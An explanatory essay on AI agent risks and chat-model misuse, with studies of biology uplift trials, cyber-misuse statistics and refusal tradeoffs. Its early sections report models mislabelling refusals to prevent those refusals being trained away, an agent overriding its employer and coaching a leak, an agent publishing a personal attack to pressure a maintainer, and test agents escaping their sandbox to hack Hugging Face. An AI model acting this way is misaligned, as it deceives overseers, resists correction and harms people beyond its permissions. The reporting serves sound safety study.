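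The third failure can occur without tools or a long task. Lynch and colleagues asked models to judge, in a single answer, whether another model had followed its instructions. In each of the 18 transcripts, the other model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said that developers would use this label to train such refusals away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. When the prompt said that the "compliant" label would lead to that training, its error rate fell to 16.7%. Claude Opus 4.8's error rate fell from 74.4% to 3.3%. The four models from other developers gave the wrong label in between 1.1% and 14.4% of calls under the first wording, though the transcripts featured values that Claude models may be especially inclined to defend. A stricter definition of the labels cut the errors sharply. An explicit option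 to decline also helped, but Claude models still mislabelled between 4.4% and 26.7% of cases under the first wording.

In the last scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 found that its fictional employer was about to publish a misleading safety result and raised the problem with management. When management told it to drop the matter, it tried to email outside auditors, but the software blocked the attempt. It then gave a frightened junior employee the evidence and helped her word a question for a channel shared with researchers at other AI companies. Those researchers asked for the test to be rerun. The experimenters had no reliable way to count this kind of coaching, so the last column of the table covers only leaks by the model itself, which were rare.

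Lynch and colleagues warn that they went looking for failures. They adjusted the scenarios against particular models, so another model's low score may only mean that nobody found the version that would make it fail. The results don't estimate how often agents misbehave at work, and they are a poor basis for ranking developers. They do show that a model can be prone to one kind of failure and not the other. DeepSeek V4 never sabotaged the experiment covertly but always helped hide the fraud, while Sonnet 4.6 overrode its employer in more than half its runs and never altered the founder's records. A developer who makes a model more obedient could also make it more willing to help with wrongdoing.

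### Three real incidents

Lynch and colleagues also describe a case from outside the laboratory. A volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts, rejected a code change from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on him to pressure him into reversing the decision. Any chat model could have written the attack for somebody who asked, but the agent also published it, without a person having to decide that the attack was a good idea.

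In November 2025 Anthropic reported a largely automated espionage campaign in which attackers broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. They used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to carry out many stages of the operation and decide what to do next. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) later compared the campaign with other misuse of Claude. The attackers used 30 of the techniques in a standard catalogue of cyberattacks, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users did. They differed from those users in having built software around the model that let it link the techniques together on its own. As in any other misuse, people intended the harm, but they needed much less human labour to carry it out.

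The third incident had no human attacker. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, and the models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the result as "dangerous actions that no human directed". According to OpenAI, the agents were meant to work without internet access, but they got out of their test environment and searched other companies' systems for the test answers. Some reasoned that this was probably unauthorised and carried on, while others refused to take part.

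The scale would have been hard for people to match. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face found about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days. The agents ran their own code on 41 of the company's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Greenblatt (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately but used an unauthorised message board (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

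The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Tasks from that group made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the board. So the persistence that helps an agent finish a hard task also drove these agents to extremes when the task may have been impossible, and the break-in didn't improve their scores.

OpenAI (2026) had deliberately reduced the models' refusals for this test and switched off the filters that its products use, so the result does not show how a released product normally behaves. The company later found that running the test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software could cut the tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold, and that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. Both findings are OpenAI's own and were made in hindsight, but they suggest that ordinary harm prevention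 makes a large difference to what an agent does.

Outside scrutiny was limited. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research investigated the agents' behaviour, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. An OpenAI team had seen early signs of the trouble in late May. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta have also said their models hacked real systems during testing.

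### How far cyber misuse relies on agents

Dramatic incidents are weak evidence of what most criminals do with a model. Guru and colleagues looked more broadly, at 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 80% had misused Claude Code. On its face, this supports the view that the danger lies in agents.

But people can use a coding agent to prepare an attack without letting it carry the attack out. Most of the misuse was preparation, which a chat model can also help with. The most common activity, found in 69% of the accounts, was developing tools such as malicious software, which a person might then use. Only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used the model to move from one machine to another inside a victim's network. These accounts were more dangerous, with an average risk score of 56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for the whole group.

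Guru and colleagues also found no statistically significant difference in risk between people who used only the chat window, only the programming interface or only the coding agent. This is the study's strongest evidence against ignoring chat. One weakness is that Anthropic designed the risk score itself. The score adds up the threat the person poses, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential impact. It doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, so similar scores don't prove that chat users did as much damage.

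The sample may also over-represent agents. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) explains that the 832 accounts are a subset of those the company banned. The researchers chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, and agents leave long records of what they did. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, with more of them working inside networks, although better detection may explain part of the rise.

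### Which of these harms needed an agent

A useful test is whether the harm would still have happened if the model's output had gone to a person first. The Hugging Face break-in clearly would not have, because nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack and nobody would have typed in thousands of commands to carry it out. The unwanted post to a public website and the attack on the matplotlib maintainer probably would not have happened either, since each depended on an agent publishing something without asking.

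Covert sabotage is a less clear case. A chat model could slip a fault into code that a researcher then copies and runs. But the researcher could read the code first, and the model could not later change files or post a false report, as an agent with lasting access can.

The espionage campaign differed from chat-assisted hacking mainly in how much of the work the attackers had to do themselves. A chat model could have advised them at many stages, but they would have needed more staff or had fewer victims. This difference is large in practice, and it grows as agents complete longer tasks. Safeguards in chat still have a role, because people who lack the skill to build an automated system can ask for help one question at a time.

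The other failures depended much less on autonomy. A mislabelling model can cause harm as long as some software acts on its answer. A chat model could also coach an employee to leak, although the agent got its evidence through its access to the company's files. The founder hiding $35,000 could have pasted his spreadsheet into a chat window, asked for a tidier version and a friendly note to investors, and sent both himself. Using an agent saved him only a few minutes of copying, and a refusal would have been just as useful in either setting.

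## When the information itself is the danger

The founder hiding $35,000 wanted a model to do clerical work. Other people who want to cause harm lack knowledge, and a correct answer may supply it. Answering takes no tools or long task, so this is the clearest way a chat model might be seriously dangerous.

### Information hazards

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, and a chat model that gives a would-be poisoner a wrong answer may even protect people.

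Several of Bostrom's categories apply to chat models. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard can arise without specifics, because a general approach, or proof that something is possible, can be enough for a well-prepared person to cause harm. An attention hazard arises when someone points out an especially promising way to do harm, even if it has already been published. Attackers have many options to consider, and this narrows their search. An enemy hazard is the risk that information will strengthen someone who wants to harm us.

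One conversation with a chat model could involve all of these. The model can recite a fact, suggest an approach and rank the options for a user who doesn't know where to start. It usually cannot tell whether that user is an enemy.

Bostrom also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information can backfire, as when the British government tried to ban the memoir *Spycatcher* and made it a bestseller. A user might likewise infer from a refusal, or from AI companies' public warnings about biological weapons, that a question is worth pursuing. Bostrom's paper catalogues the ways information can do harm but doesn't estimate how common or serious each one is.

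### What a chat model adds to a library

A library or search engine supplies documents, which the reader then has to interpret and apply. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) points out that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading material, and that a website can't help a reader who gets stuck. A chat model can select the reliable parts, combine them and explain them at the reader's level. It may also explain practical knowledge that specialists rarely write down. When something goes wrong, the user can describe the problem and ask what to change.

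A case in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows that last difference. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to develop software for a guided rocket and test-fired one. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the group asked Claude why. No book could have answered, because the question was about that particular rocket. The group used Claude's coding agent, but a chat model can also diagnose a failure from a description. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the group's requests but missed others, and the company has no evidence that the group ever fielded a working weapon.

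The best-known demonstrations in biology come from experts. The biologist Kevin Esvelt gave one for the White House in 2023, according to Ynet's *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. He asked ChatGPT for help with a pathogen capable of mass casualties, then had a colleague carry the unassembled components into a meeting. He is especially worried that chatbots combine scientific guidance with strategic planning. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company had hired to test an unreleased chatbot, "went cold" when it explained how to plan a massacre.

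Experts like these can judge whether an answer is accurate, but their success is little evidence of what a beginner could do with it. Developers replied similarly, according to GNET, a research network on extremism and technology. They said the published examples did not "meaningfully increase" an untrained person's ability to cause harm, and that newer models would refuse some of the most serious requests.

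### The objection that it is already public

Pearl (2026), in *Report Says ‘Hundreds’ of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, gives an everyday example of the objection. Members of the jihadist group Boko Haram reportedly asked a chatbot how to modify their motorcycles for jumping, then used the motorcycles in an attack. Pearl thinks a reputable book on the subject would probably have helped them too. Narayanan and Kapoor argue similarly that information about pathogens is already online.

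The reply is that published information can still be hard to use, because a novice has to find it, judge which of several conflicting accounts is right, and join the pieces together. According to Fortune (2025), Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company worried less about entirely new biological threats than about people "replicating things that experts already are very familiar with". On this view, the fact that the knowledge already exists is not reassuring.

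Suppose a project depends on ten choices between published sources that disagree, and one wrong choice ruins it. Someone who chooses correctly 70% of the time has about a 3% chance (0.7^10) of getting all ten right. If a chat model's advice raises their accuracy to 90%, the chance rises to about 35% (0.9^10), roughly twelve times as high, even though the model revealed nothing unpublished. With only two choices, the chance would rise from 49% to 81%, which is less than double.

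The objection is therefore strongest for simple harms, where a book is nearly as useful, and weakest for long, complicated projects. But real projects also require materials and practical skill, and lacking either can keep the chance of success close to zero, whatever a person has read.

A controlled comparison could decide between the two positions. Researchers would give people with a model and people with only the internet the same task and the same amount of time, then measure how far each group got. The groups should do about equally well if the objection is right, but if the reply is right, the model's advantage should grow with the number of pieces of information people have to combine. Anthropic found a clear advantage when the task was to write a plan and none in a very small laboratory pilot, so the answer may depend on the kind of task. Records of real conversations can't settle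 the question because they don't show what the person would have found elsewhere.

### What people asked ChatGPT

Those records do show that people ask for dangerous information. In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of ChatGPT users had asked how to make poisons and biological weapons. Pearl dates the requests to the summer of 2025, and OpenAI says most of them were about poisons. According to the Journal's sources, who included current and former AI company employees, biology and terrorism experts later reviewed the exchanges and judged some answers "deadly accurate".

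The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* reports that some users got step-by-step guides that employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI had internally rated GPT-5 as high-risk that summer because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding problematic answers after the release, yet the company lowered the rating in the autumn. Executives reportedly told staff that the models shouldn't refuse requests too often, for fear of blocking health researchers.

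OpenAI suspended the accounts but did not report them to the authorities, and the law did not require it to. It told the Journal that it alerts the police when it finds a credible danger in the real world, and that it can identify and disrupt attempts to get harmful biological information.

Hundreds of people are a tiny share of ChatGPT's users, and some may have been curious or testing the product. Neither Pearl nor The Decoder reports that any of them made anything. The count also covers only the people somebody noticed. Still, the report suggests that some people will use a chat model this way and that refusal training does not reliably stop them. Account monitoring found these users, but only after some had their answers.

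The Decoder calls it an open question whether chatbots create new risks or simply make existing information easier to find. But making information easier to find is itself a new risk if the difficulty of finding it was what held somebody back.

### Five cases in which intent stayed unclear

Anthropic also described five cases of biological research that could have supported weapons development. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries and did not claim that any of the researchers meant harm. The classifiers that screen requests to Claude treated the cases very differently.

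| Who was using Claude | What the classifiers did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| A platform serving dozens of life scientists, some with links to military institutions | Blocked the request that led Anthropic to the platform | Anthropic banned the accounts and told the authorities and other AI companies; the operator was back within days |
| A researcher with a credible institutional background, over several weeks | Kept the work off Claude's stronger models | Anthropic banned the user and judged that Claude's help had been mainly clerical |
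| A customer of a reseller, writing a grant application for a state-associated laboratory | Let the work through because of its stated aim | Anthropic banned the account |
| A researcher in a state-supported programme with medical aims | Let most of the work through, by design | Anthropic banned the account for evading its regional limits |
| A researcher in a national programme, who told Claude to keep parts of progress reports vague | Let most of the work through, by design | Anthropic banned the account for breaking its rules on supported regions |

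In the first case, the classifier blocked the request for help with a grant application, but it was mainly useful as an alarm. Anthropic investigated because the research was described in the application as civilian but would be carried out at a military institute. An agent's developer can raise the same kind of alarm, but here the suspicious material was ordinary text for a human reader.

The bans in the last two cases were based on where the researchers were, so Anthropic did not have to decide what the research was for, which it says it often cannot do. The same work can lead to a vaccine or a weapon, and skilled people with hostile aims can present it as medicine. Researchers may not know the purpose of their own work. The Soviet Union's Biopreparat programme employed thousands of scientists, most of whom thought that their work was basic or defensive. If a model had asked them about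 their intentions, their honest answers would not have helped it identify the weapons work.

Anthropic says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat. It searched 30 days of activity linked to adversarial states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. But Anthropic is an interested party that chose which cases to publish, and outsiders cannot check its judgements because it withheld the details.

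Anthropic's five cases involve working scientists, several with state support, who are not the people most experts fear. In a survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, 70% of more than 100 national security experts said that AI meaningfully raises the risk of somebody developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that these experts saw the chief threat in less skilled people and states. The scientists in Anthropic's cases could use more of what a model offers, but they also have more ways to manage without it.

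### Whether refusing changes anything when open models exist

The platform in the first case gives the open-weight objection some support. Its developer built a system that sent requests to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them. Claude wrote much of the code because the developer had presented the work as a way to reduce excessive refusals. For the rerouted requests, Claude's safeguards may have changed only which model answered.

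The researcher in the second case instead exchanged thousands of messages with Claude's weakest models after the classifiers blocked the stronger ones. The refusals seem to have made the help worse but not ended it. A refusal's effect depends on how good the next available model is, and there are measurements of this for hacking.

In the summer of 2026, government institutes in Britain and the United States tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. In a simulated attack on a company's network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5, according to the US standards agency NIST. It also failed all 41 tasks involving flaws in part of the Chrome browser, while the leading models succeeded at 20 on average. According to TechInformed, the institutes tested the closed models without the safeguards that the public versions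 have. The results therefore suggest that attackers in mid-2026 would have gained a lot if the closed models had been released without safeguards.

Open models then improved quickly. In October, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro, which solved 81% of the tasks on the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, up from 33.3% for Kimi K3 (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). Moonshot had removed material related to cyberattacks from the newer model's training. A version trained with that material solved 90.5%.

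Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reports that Moonshot noticed the model's hacking ability rising steadily during training, although nobody had set out to teach it. The company traced the rise to security content in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both, kept the ordinary coding tasks and measured the difference.

The removal had a modest effect. The share of tasks the model failed doubled, from 9.5% to 19%, but general progress had added 57 percentage points since Kimi K3, and the removal reversed fewer than ten of them. Attackers can also choose another model. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7%, so the removal lowered the best open-model score in this comparison only from 90.5% to 85.7%.

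Removing knowledge has one large advantage over refusal training, because a user who downloads the model cannot recover the knowledge by stripping out its refusals. They would have to teach it the missing skills, which takes data and expertise. Moonshot's stated aim was only to keep open models from extending the frontier of hacking ability, and it said K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old software that rarely gets a security review. Both arguments are reasonable, but 81% is a high score for a model that nobody can withdraw after its release.

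Refusals by closed models might limit what open models can do. Some developers train their models on the answers of stronger ones, which is called distillation, and the White House has accused Moonshot of doing this with Claude. The Decoder suggests that Moonshot's Kimi K3 may have been weak at hacking because Claude's classifiers block advanced questions on the subject, which would leave few such answers to learn from. But Anthropic found that a distilled model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even when the answers it trains on contain little about either, and that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to it. Kimi's improvement within a few months suggests that any such gap closes quickly.

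Safeguards on a closed model are therefore best seen as a way to delay skilled and determined users. If open models gain a dangerous ability six months after closed ones, refusals can keep it from those users for six months at most. The delay helps most where defenders can act in that time, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before attackers can exploit them. Defences against biological weapons may take years to build, so a delay of a few months helps less. Refusals may stop people for longer if they never look for another model.

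### The cost to legitimate researchers

Refusals have become a greater obstacle to legitimate research as models have become more capable. Anthropic aimed the safeguards on its 2025 models mostly at novices who might recreate known weapons. It was confident that those models could not give sophisticated users meaningful help with dangerous research. It is no longer confident of this for its newest models, and Claude Fable 5 restricts a wide range of biology questions that have both peaceful and hostile uses. Those are often the questions scientists would most want a capable model to answer.

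Because hostile users are rare, even an accurate filter mostly stops legitimate ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 scientists and 10 hostile users ask about a sensitive subject, and that a filter blocks 5% of the scientists and 90% of the hostile users. It stops 5,000 scientists and nine hostile users. If each blocked scientist loses $100 worth of work, the filter costs $500,000 and is worth using only if stopping a hostile user prevents more than about $56,000 of expected harm. Stopping one could easily prevent that much harm if the subject has any realistic link to a pandemic, but probably would not for most ordinary toxicology, which any pharmacist can look up.

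Verifying users is one way to reduce this problem. Esvelt wants companies to restrict more biological information to approved people. Anthropic similarly expects to combine filters for the most dangerous content with special access for researchers it trusts. This would let a vaccine laboratory work without interruption while keeping out a novice with no credentials.

Verification would work less well against the kind of user in Anthropic's five cases. Scientists in a state programme have real credentials, so the company would still have to judge their institutions and governments. Verification also shuts out honest researchers who work alone or in the wrong country, and it requires the company to keep records of what its users ask. Even so, it seems better than a filter that has to infer each user's intentions from the text.

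### A developer that held back its models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company has paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. He writes that whether people can misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon "depends on what safeguards its developers put in place". The company's six-week delay in training its next model is a separate measure, meant mainly to improve security and alignment.

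The decision is informative because it is expensive. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) notes that Amodei's essay appeared less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, when holding back products must have been especially unwelcome. Amodei's earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), lists loss of control as a danger alongside misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism. So at least one developer that takes the danger from agents seriously also considers misuse serious enough to delay its products.

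The pause is evidence of what Anthropic believes, though the company benefits from a reputation for caution. But some of its critics share the belief. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls the standards that Anthropic aims for "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, but accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. The pause is weaker evidence about chat in particular, because the same new models would run in both chat products and agents. Anthropic may be as worried about automated hacking as about answers to biology questions.

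## How much chat models help people attempt dangerous work

Anthropic's pause assumes that a capable model without good filters would help people do serious harm. Researchers measure this help as uplift, which is how much better people perform with a model than a control group does without one. Most of the trials so far concern biology. Nobody can ethically test whether a model helps someone make a weapon, so each study uses a safer substitute. Much of the disagreement about the results is about how good those substitutes are.

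### How an uplift study works

In an uplift study, researchers recruit the kind of people they are worried about, often novices, and randomly assign them to two groups, as in a drug trial. One group has a chat model and the internet, and the other has only the internet. If people could choose their group, the most motivated might pick the model, and the effect of their motivation would be mistaken for uplift. Random assignment makes the groups roughly alike at the start, so the gap between their results is an estimate of what the model adds.

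Researchers should also choose the main outcome before they see any results. A long study yields dozens of measurements, and some will look impressive by luck. If a model has no effect and the researchers check 20 independent measurements, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% test of significance is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. It also helps if the graders don't know which participants had access to the model.

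The first trials asked people to write plans, and found little benefit from chat models. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with a language model and some with only the internet. The plans did not differ significantly in viability (p = 0.64) (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). In OpenAI's study of 50 biology experts and 50 students the same year, those with GPT-4 gave slightly more accurate and complete answers than those with only the internet, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Both studies tested models from 2023, which were far weaker than today's.

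### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The nonprofit Active Site ran a trial in a real laboratory between June and August 2025, because a good plan is of little use to someone who can't carry it out. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 153 novices, four-fifths of them undergraduates. Participants worked alone with low-risk materials for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks together modeled a process for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

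The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group with access to chat models and 76 to a group without. The first group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with safety classifiers switched off, so the trial measured how much the models could help novices with few safeguards in place. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions for reaching them. Staff then assessed the samples without knowing which group each came from.

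The main outcome, registered in advance, was finishing all three of the core tasks. Four people with models managed it (5.2%), and so did five people without (6.6%). Dividing the first rate by the second gives the risk ratio:

(4/77) / (5/76) = 0.0519 / 0.0658 = 0.79

People with models succeeded about a fifth less often than people without them, a ratio of 0.79. But the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true ratios that fit the data, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Across that range, models could cut a 6.6% success rate to 1.6% or raise it to 17%. The trial therefore doesn't rule out that models more than double a novice's chance of success, though a fivefold increase looks unlikely. Active Site points out in its summary that with so few finishers, one or two lucky people can swing the result. Two more successes in the model group would have raised the ratio from 0.79 to 1.18.

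The trial had little statistical power because the tasks were much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

After the fact, they also pooled the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated that having a language model makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. The more detailed measurements also mostly favored the group with language models, which was ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps. Its clearest advantage was in cell culture, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without them, and did so about six days sooner.

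The pooled estimate deserves less weight than a preregistered outcome, because the researchers chose the method after seeing how few people had finished. Still, it seems most likely that the models helped modestly in the trial. "No significant difference" is accurate, but readers can easily mistake it for evidence that the models made no difference.

### What forecasters had expected

Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the main outcome before anyone knew it, as reported in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed without models and 27% with them. The 17 virologists, who presumably knew the work best, were the least accurate, at 30% and 40%. The 30 superforecasters, who had a record of accurate predictions, came closest at 8% and 16%, but even they expected models to double the success rate.

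The surprising results changed opinions about the danger only a little. The forecasters had also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

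If a repeat of the trial found that 25% succeeded with models and 5% without, the median forecaster would put the chance of such an outbreak at 0.7%. If models were responsible for the whole increase from 0.3%, the added 0.4 percentage points, at $1 trillion in damage per outbreak, would be an expected loss of $4 billion a year. Avoiding that loss would justify wrongly blocking a great many biology questions. But the forecasters did not expect a result like that soon. Their median prediction was that 7% of the group with models would succeed if somebody repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

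### Larger gains on a computer

Models help novices much more when the whole task can be done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), Zhang, Knight and colleagues gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the most involved. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with models also outscored the experts, who had only the internet.

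The scores behind the multiple are low. *Novice Uplift?*, a critique of the study, puts accuracy at about 5% without models and 17% with them, a simple ratio of 3.4. If a project needed three such answers, the chance of getting them all right would rise nearly fortyfold, but only from about one in 8,000 to one in 200.

The study also has weaknesses that the laboratory trial did not. Its samples were small. Ten people without a science background answered questions over two months, and 47 people with a science background typically did one programming task each. The ten alternated between working with and without models in a fixed order rather than a random one. A few participants found some of the questions posted in full online. The comparison with experts is also uneven, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. However, one task gave everybody the key published paper,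 which probably made the models' advantage look smaller.

Despite the models' safeguards, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with both peaceful and harmful uses. This suggests that refusals in mid-2025 did little to restrict such information. It does not show how the models would have treated somebody who asked openly for help with a weapon, since participants were working through set problems, and some had experience in testing models or writing prompts. The figure also reflects participants' impressions rather than a count of refusals. Developers have since tightened their filters, including through the biology restrictions on Claude Fable 5.

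Models working alone also often scored higher than novices who had help from such models. Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that the novices were not using the models as effectively as they could have. They may have asked the wrong questions, or not known which answers to trust.

### Good explanations and better plans

A model can give excellent explanations without making its user's plan much better. Gupta and colleagues, who work at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, showed this in a trial in which 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group had only a search engine, another had an unreleased model from the start, and a third planned without the model on the first day and used it to revise on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group each came from.

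The researchers counted uplift as material only if a score rose by at least a tenth of its scale, the rise was statistically significant, and both conditions held for new and revised plans. Only the radiological plans met this test, although experts rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's in 19% of the assisted biology plans and 69% of the assisted chemistry plans. So a demonstration that a chatbot can teach like a specialist, which is what most of the alarming press reports describe, does not show how much its user gains.

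Requiring a rise in both kinds of plan is a strict rule, and it could hide a real effect that appears in only one. After Amazon added training against the radiological problem and updated its content filter, the researchers repeated the test, and the model no longer exceeded the threshold. This is rare, direct evidence that harm prevention in a chat setting can reduce measured uplift, though it is the company's own finding and concerns ordinary users more than people determined to get around a filter.

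A more recent and much smaller trial is harder to interpret. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November, compares a new model, Beam, with the open-weight Kimi K3. Novices had five hours to plan the laboratory reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using only their assigned model. The report concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift, but it also describes the trial as small, with an outlier large enough to matter, so the trial cannot show this. Comparing two models also reveals little about how much either helps beyond what novices could do with the internet alone. The comparison is better suited to judging whether releasing Beam would add much to what people can already download.

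### Bad advice or unskilled hands

One possible reason chat models helped so little in the laboratory, despite helping with tasks on a screen, is that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill and judgement that people acquire by practice and find hard to write down. A chat model can describe a technique, but it can't give the reader that practice. Hong and colleagues found some support for this explanation. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because videos show techniques instead of describing them in text.

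Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), researchers at SecureBio and RAND, found another cause. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, they reanalysed the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks of the group that had models, concentrating on one core task that began with some decisions on a computer. Sixty of the 77 people started it and 12 completed it. The original analysis had counted 56 of the 60 as having made the right decisions, so nearly four in five of those 56 seemed to have failed at the practical work.

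According to the notebooks, only 29 people began their last attempt with choices that could have worked. The other 31 were bound to fail, however skilful they were. Of the 29, 12 succeeded, a rate of 41%, which is about twice the 21% that the original count implied. The models had often given wrong advice, but Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. The newer models also handle badly written questions better.

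If all 60 had begun with workable choices and succeeded at the same 41%, about 25 would have finished instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose well may also have been better at the practical work. The reanalysis also explains only part of the null result. This was the only one of the five tasks in which the group with models did worse than the internet-only group (16% against 18%), so correcting the advice would not necessarily have had as much effect on the others. Still, the reanalysis means that some of the failure in 2025 came from the models' advice rather than their users' practical skill, and a better model can remove that part.

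The wider dispute is about how long a lack of practical skill would hold somebody back. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that "tacit knowledge" covers very different things: a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in weeks, while learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and that thousands of students, some still at school, enter a yearly competition to engineer biological systems. They also maintain that inexperience is a poor safeguard because the simplest forms of misuse need only basic skills.

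Active Site's results partly support each side. More than half of the novices without a model succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be hard to learn without a teacher. Yet about 94% of all participants failed to finish the three core tasks, even in a fully equipped and stocked laboratory. A real attempt would also require setting up the laboratory, obtaining supplies and joining the separate tasks into one project. But a determined person, unlike the participants, could take longer than eight weeks, study in the evenings and ask other people for help.

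Jia and her co-authors seem right that "tacit knowledge" is too vague to count as a single barrier. Whether the difficult part of it is an obstacle depends on the project, and the trial tested only one kind of project. Its low success rate is therefore somewhat reassuring about novices in 2025, but weak evidence about anyone else.

### People who already know biology

Novices are the easiest people to recruit for a trial, but *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training may benefit more from chat models, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. There are far fewer of them than novices, but someone who lacks only one piece of knowledge needs much less help than someone who lacks all of it, so a weaker model would probably be enough to make them dangerous.

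In April 2026 Anthropic published a trial of this kind in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or defence had 16 hours to write a complete protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The models had their safeguards removed.

| Who wrote the protocol | Number | Average critical failures |
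|---|---|---|
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.5 (an earlier trial) | 10 people | 5.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 people | 6.6 |
| Biologists with Claude Mythos Preview | 12 people | 4.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview alone, working as an agent | 5 runs | 4.0 |

The biologists with Mythos Preview did significantly better than a control group with only the internet, but the control group had just six people. The groups are small enough for luck to matter a good deal. Users of Opus 4.6 made more critical errors than users of the older Opus 4.5, perhaps by chance or perhaps because they had three days to fit in their 16 hours, while the earlier group had four.

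Nobody produced a complete protocol, and all but two of the participants left at least four critical failures in theirs. A protocol with four fatal errors would fail just as one with seven would, but the improvement still matters because fewer errors are left to fix, and a biologist working in the lab might find some of them. Anthropic adds that even a perfect protocol would be difficult for experts to carry out.

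In a second trial, ten such biologists were asked for a detailed plan involving a catastrophic biological agent. The graders judged no plan to be both much improved by the model and likely to succeed. They noticed that the model would elaborate on a participant's unworkable idea without challenging it. This failure differs from a novice's inability to follow instructions, and it is more persistent, recurring in tests of later models.

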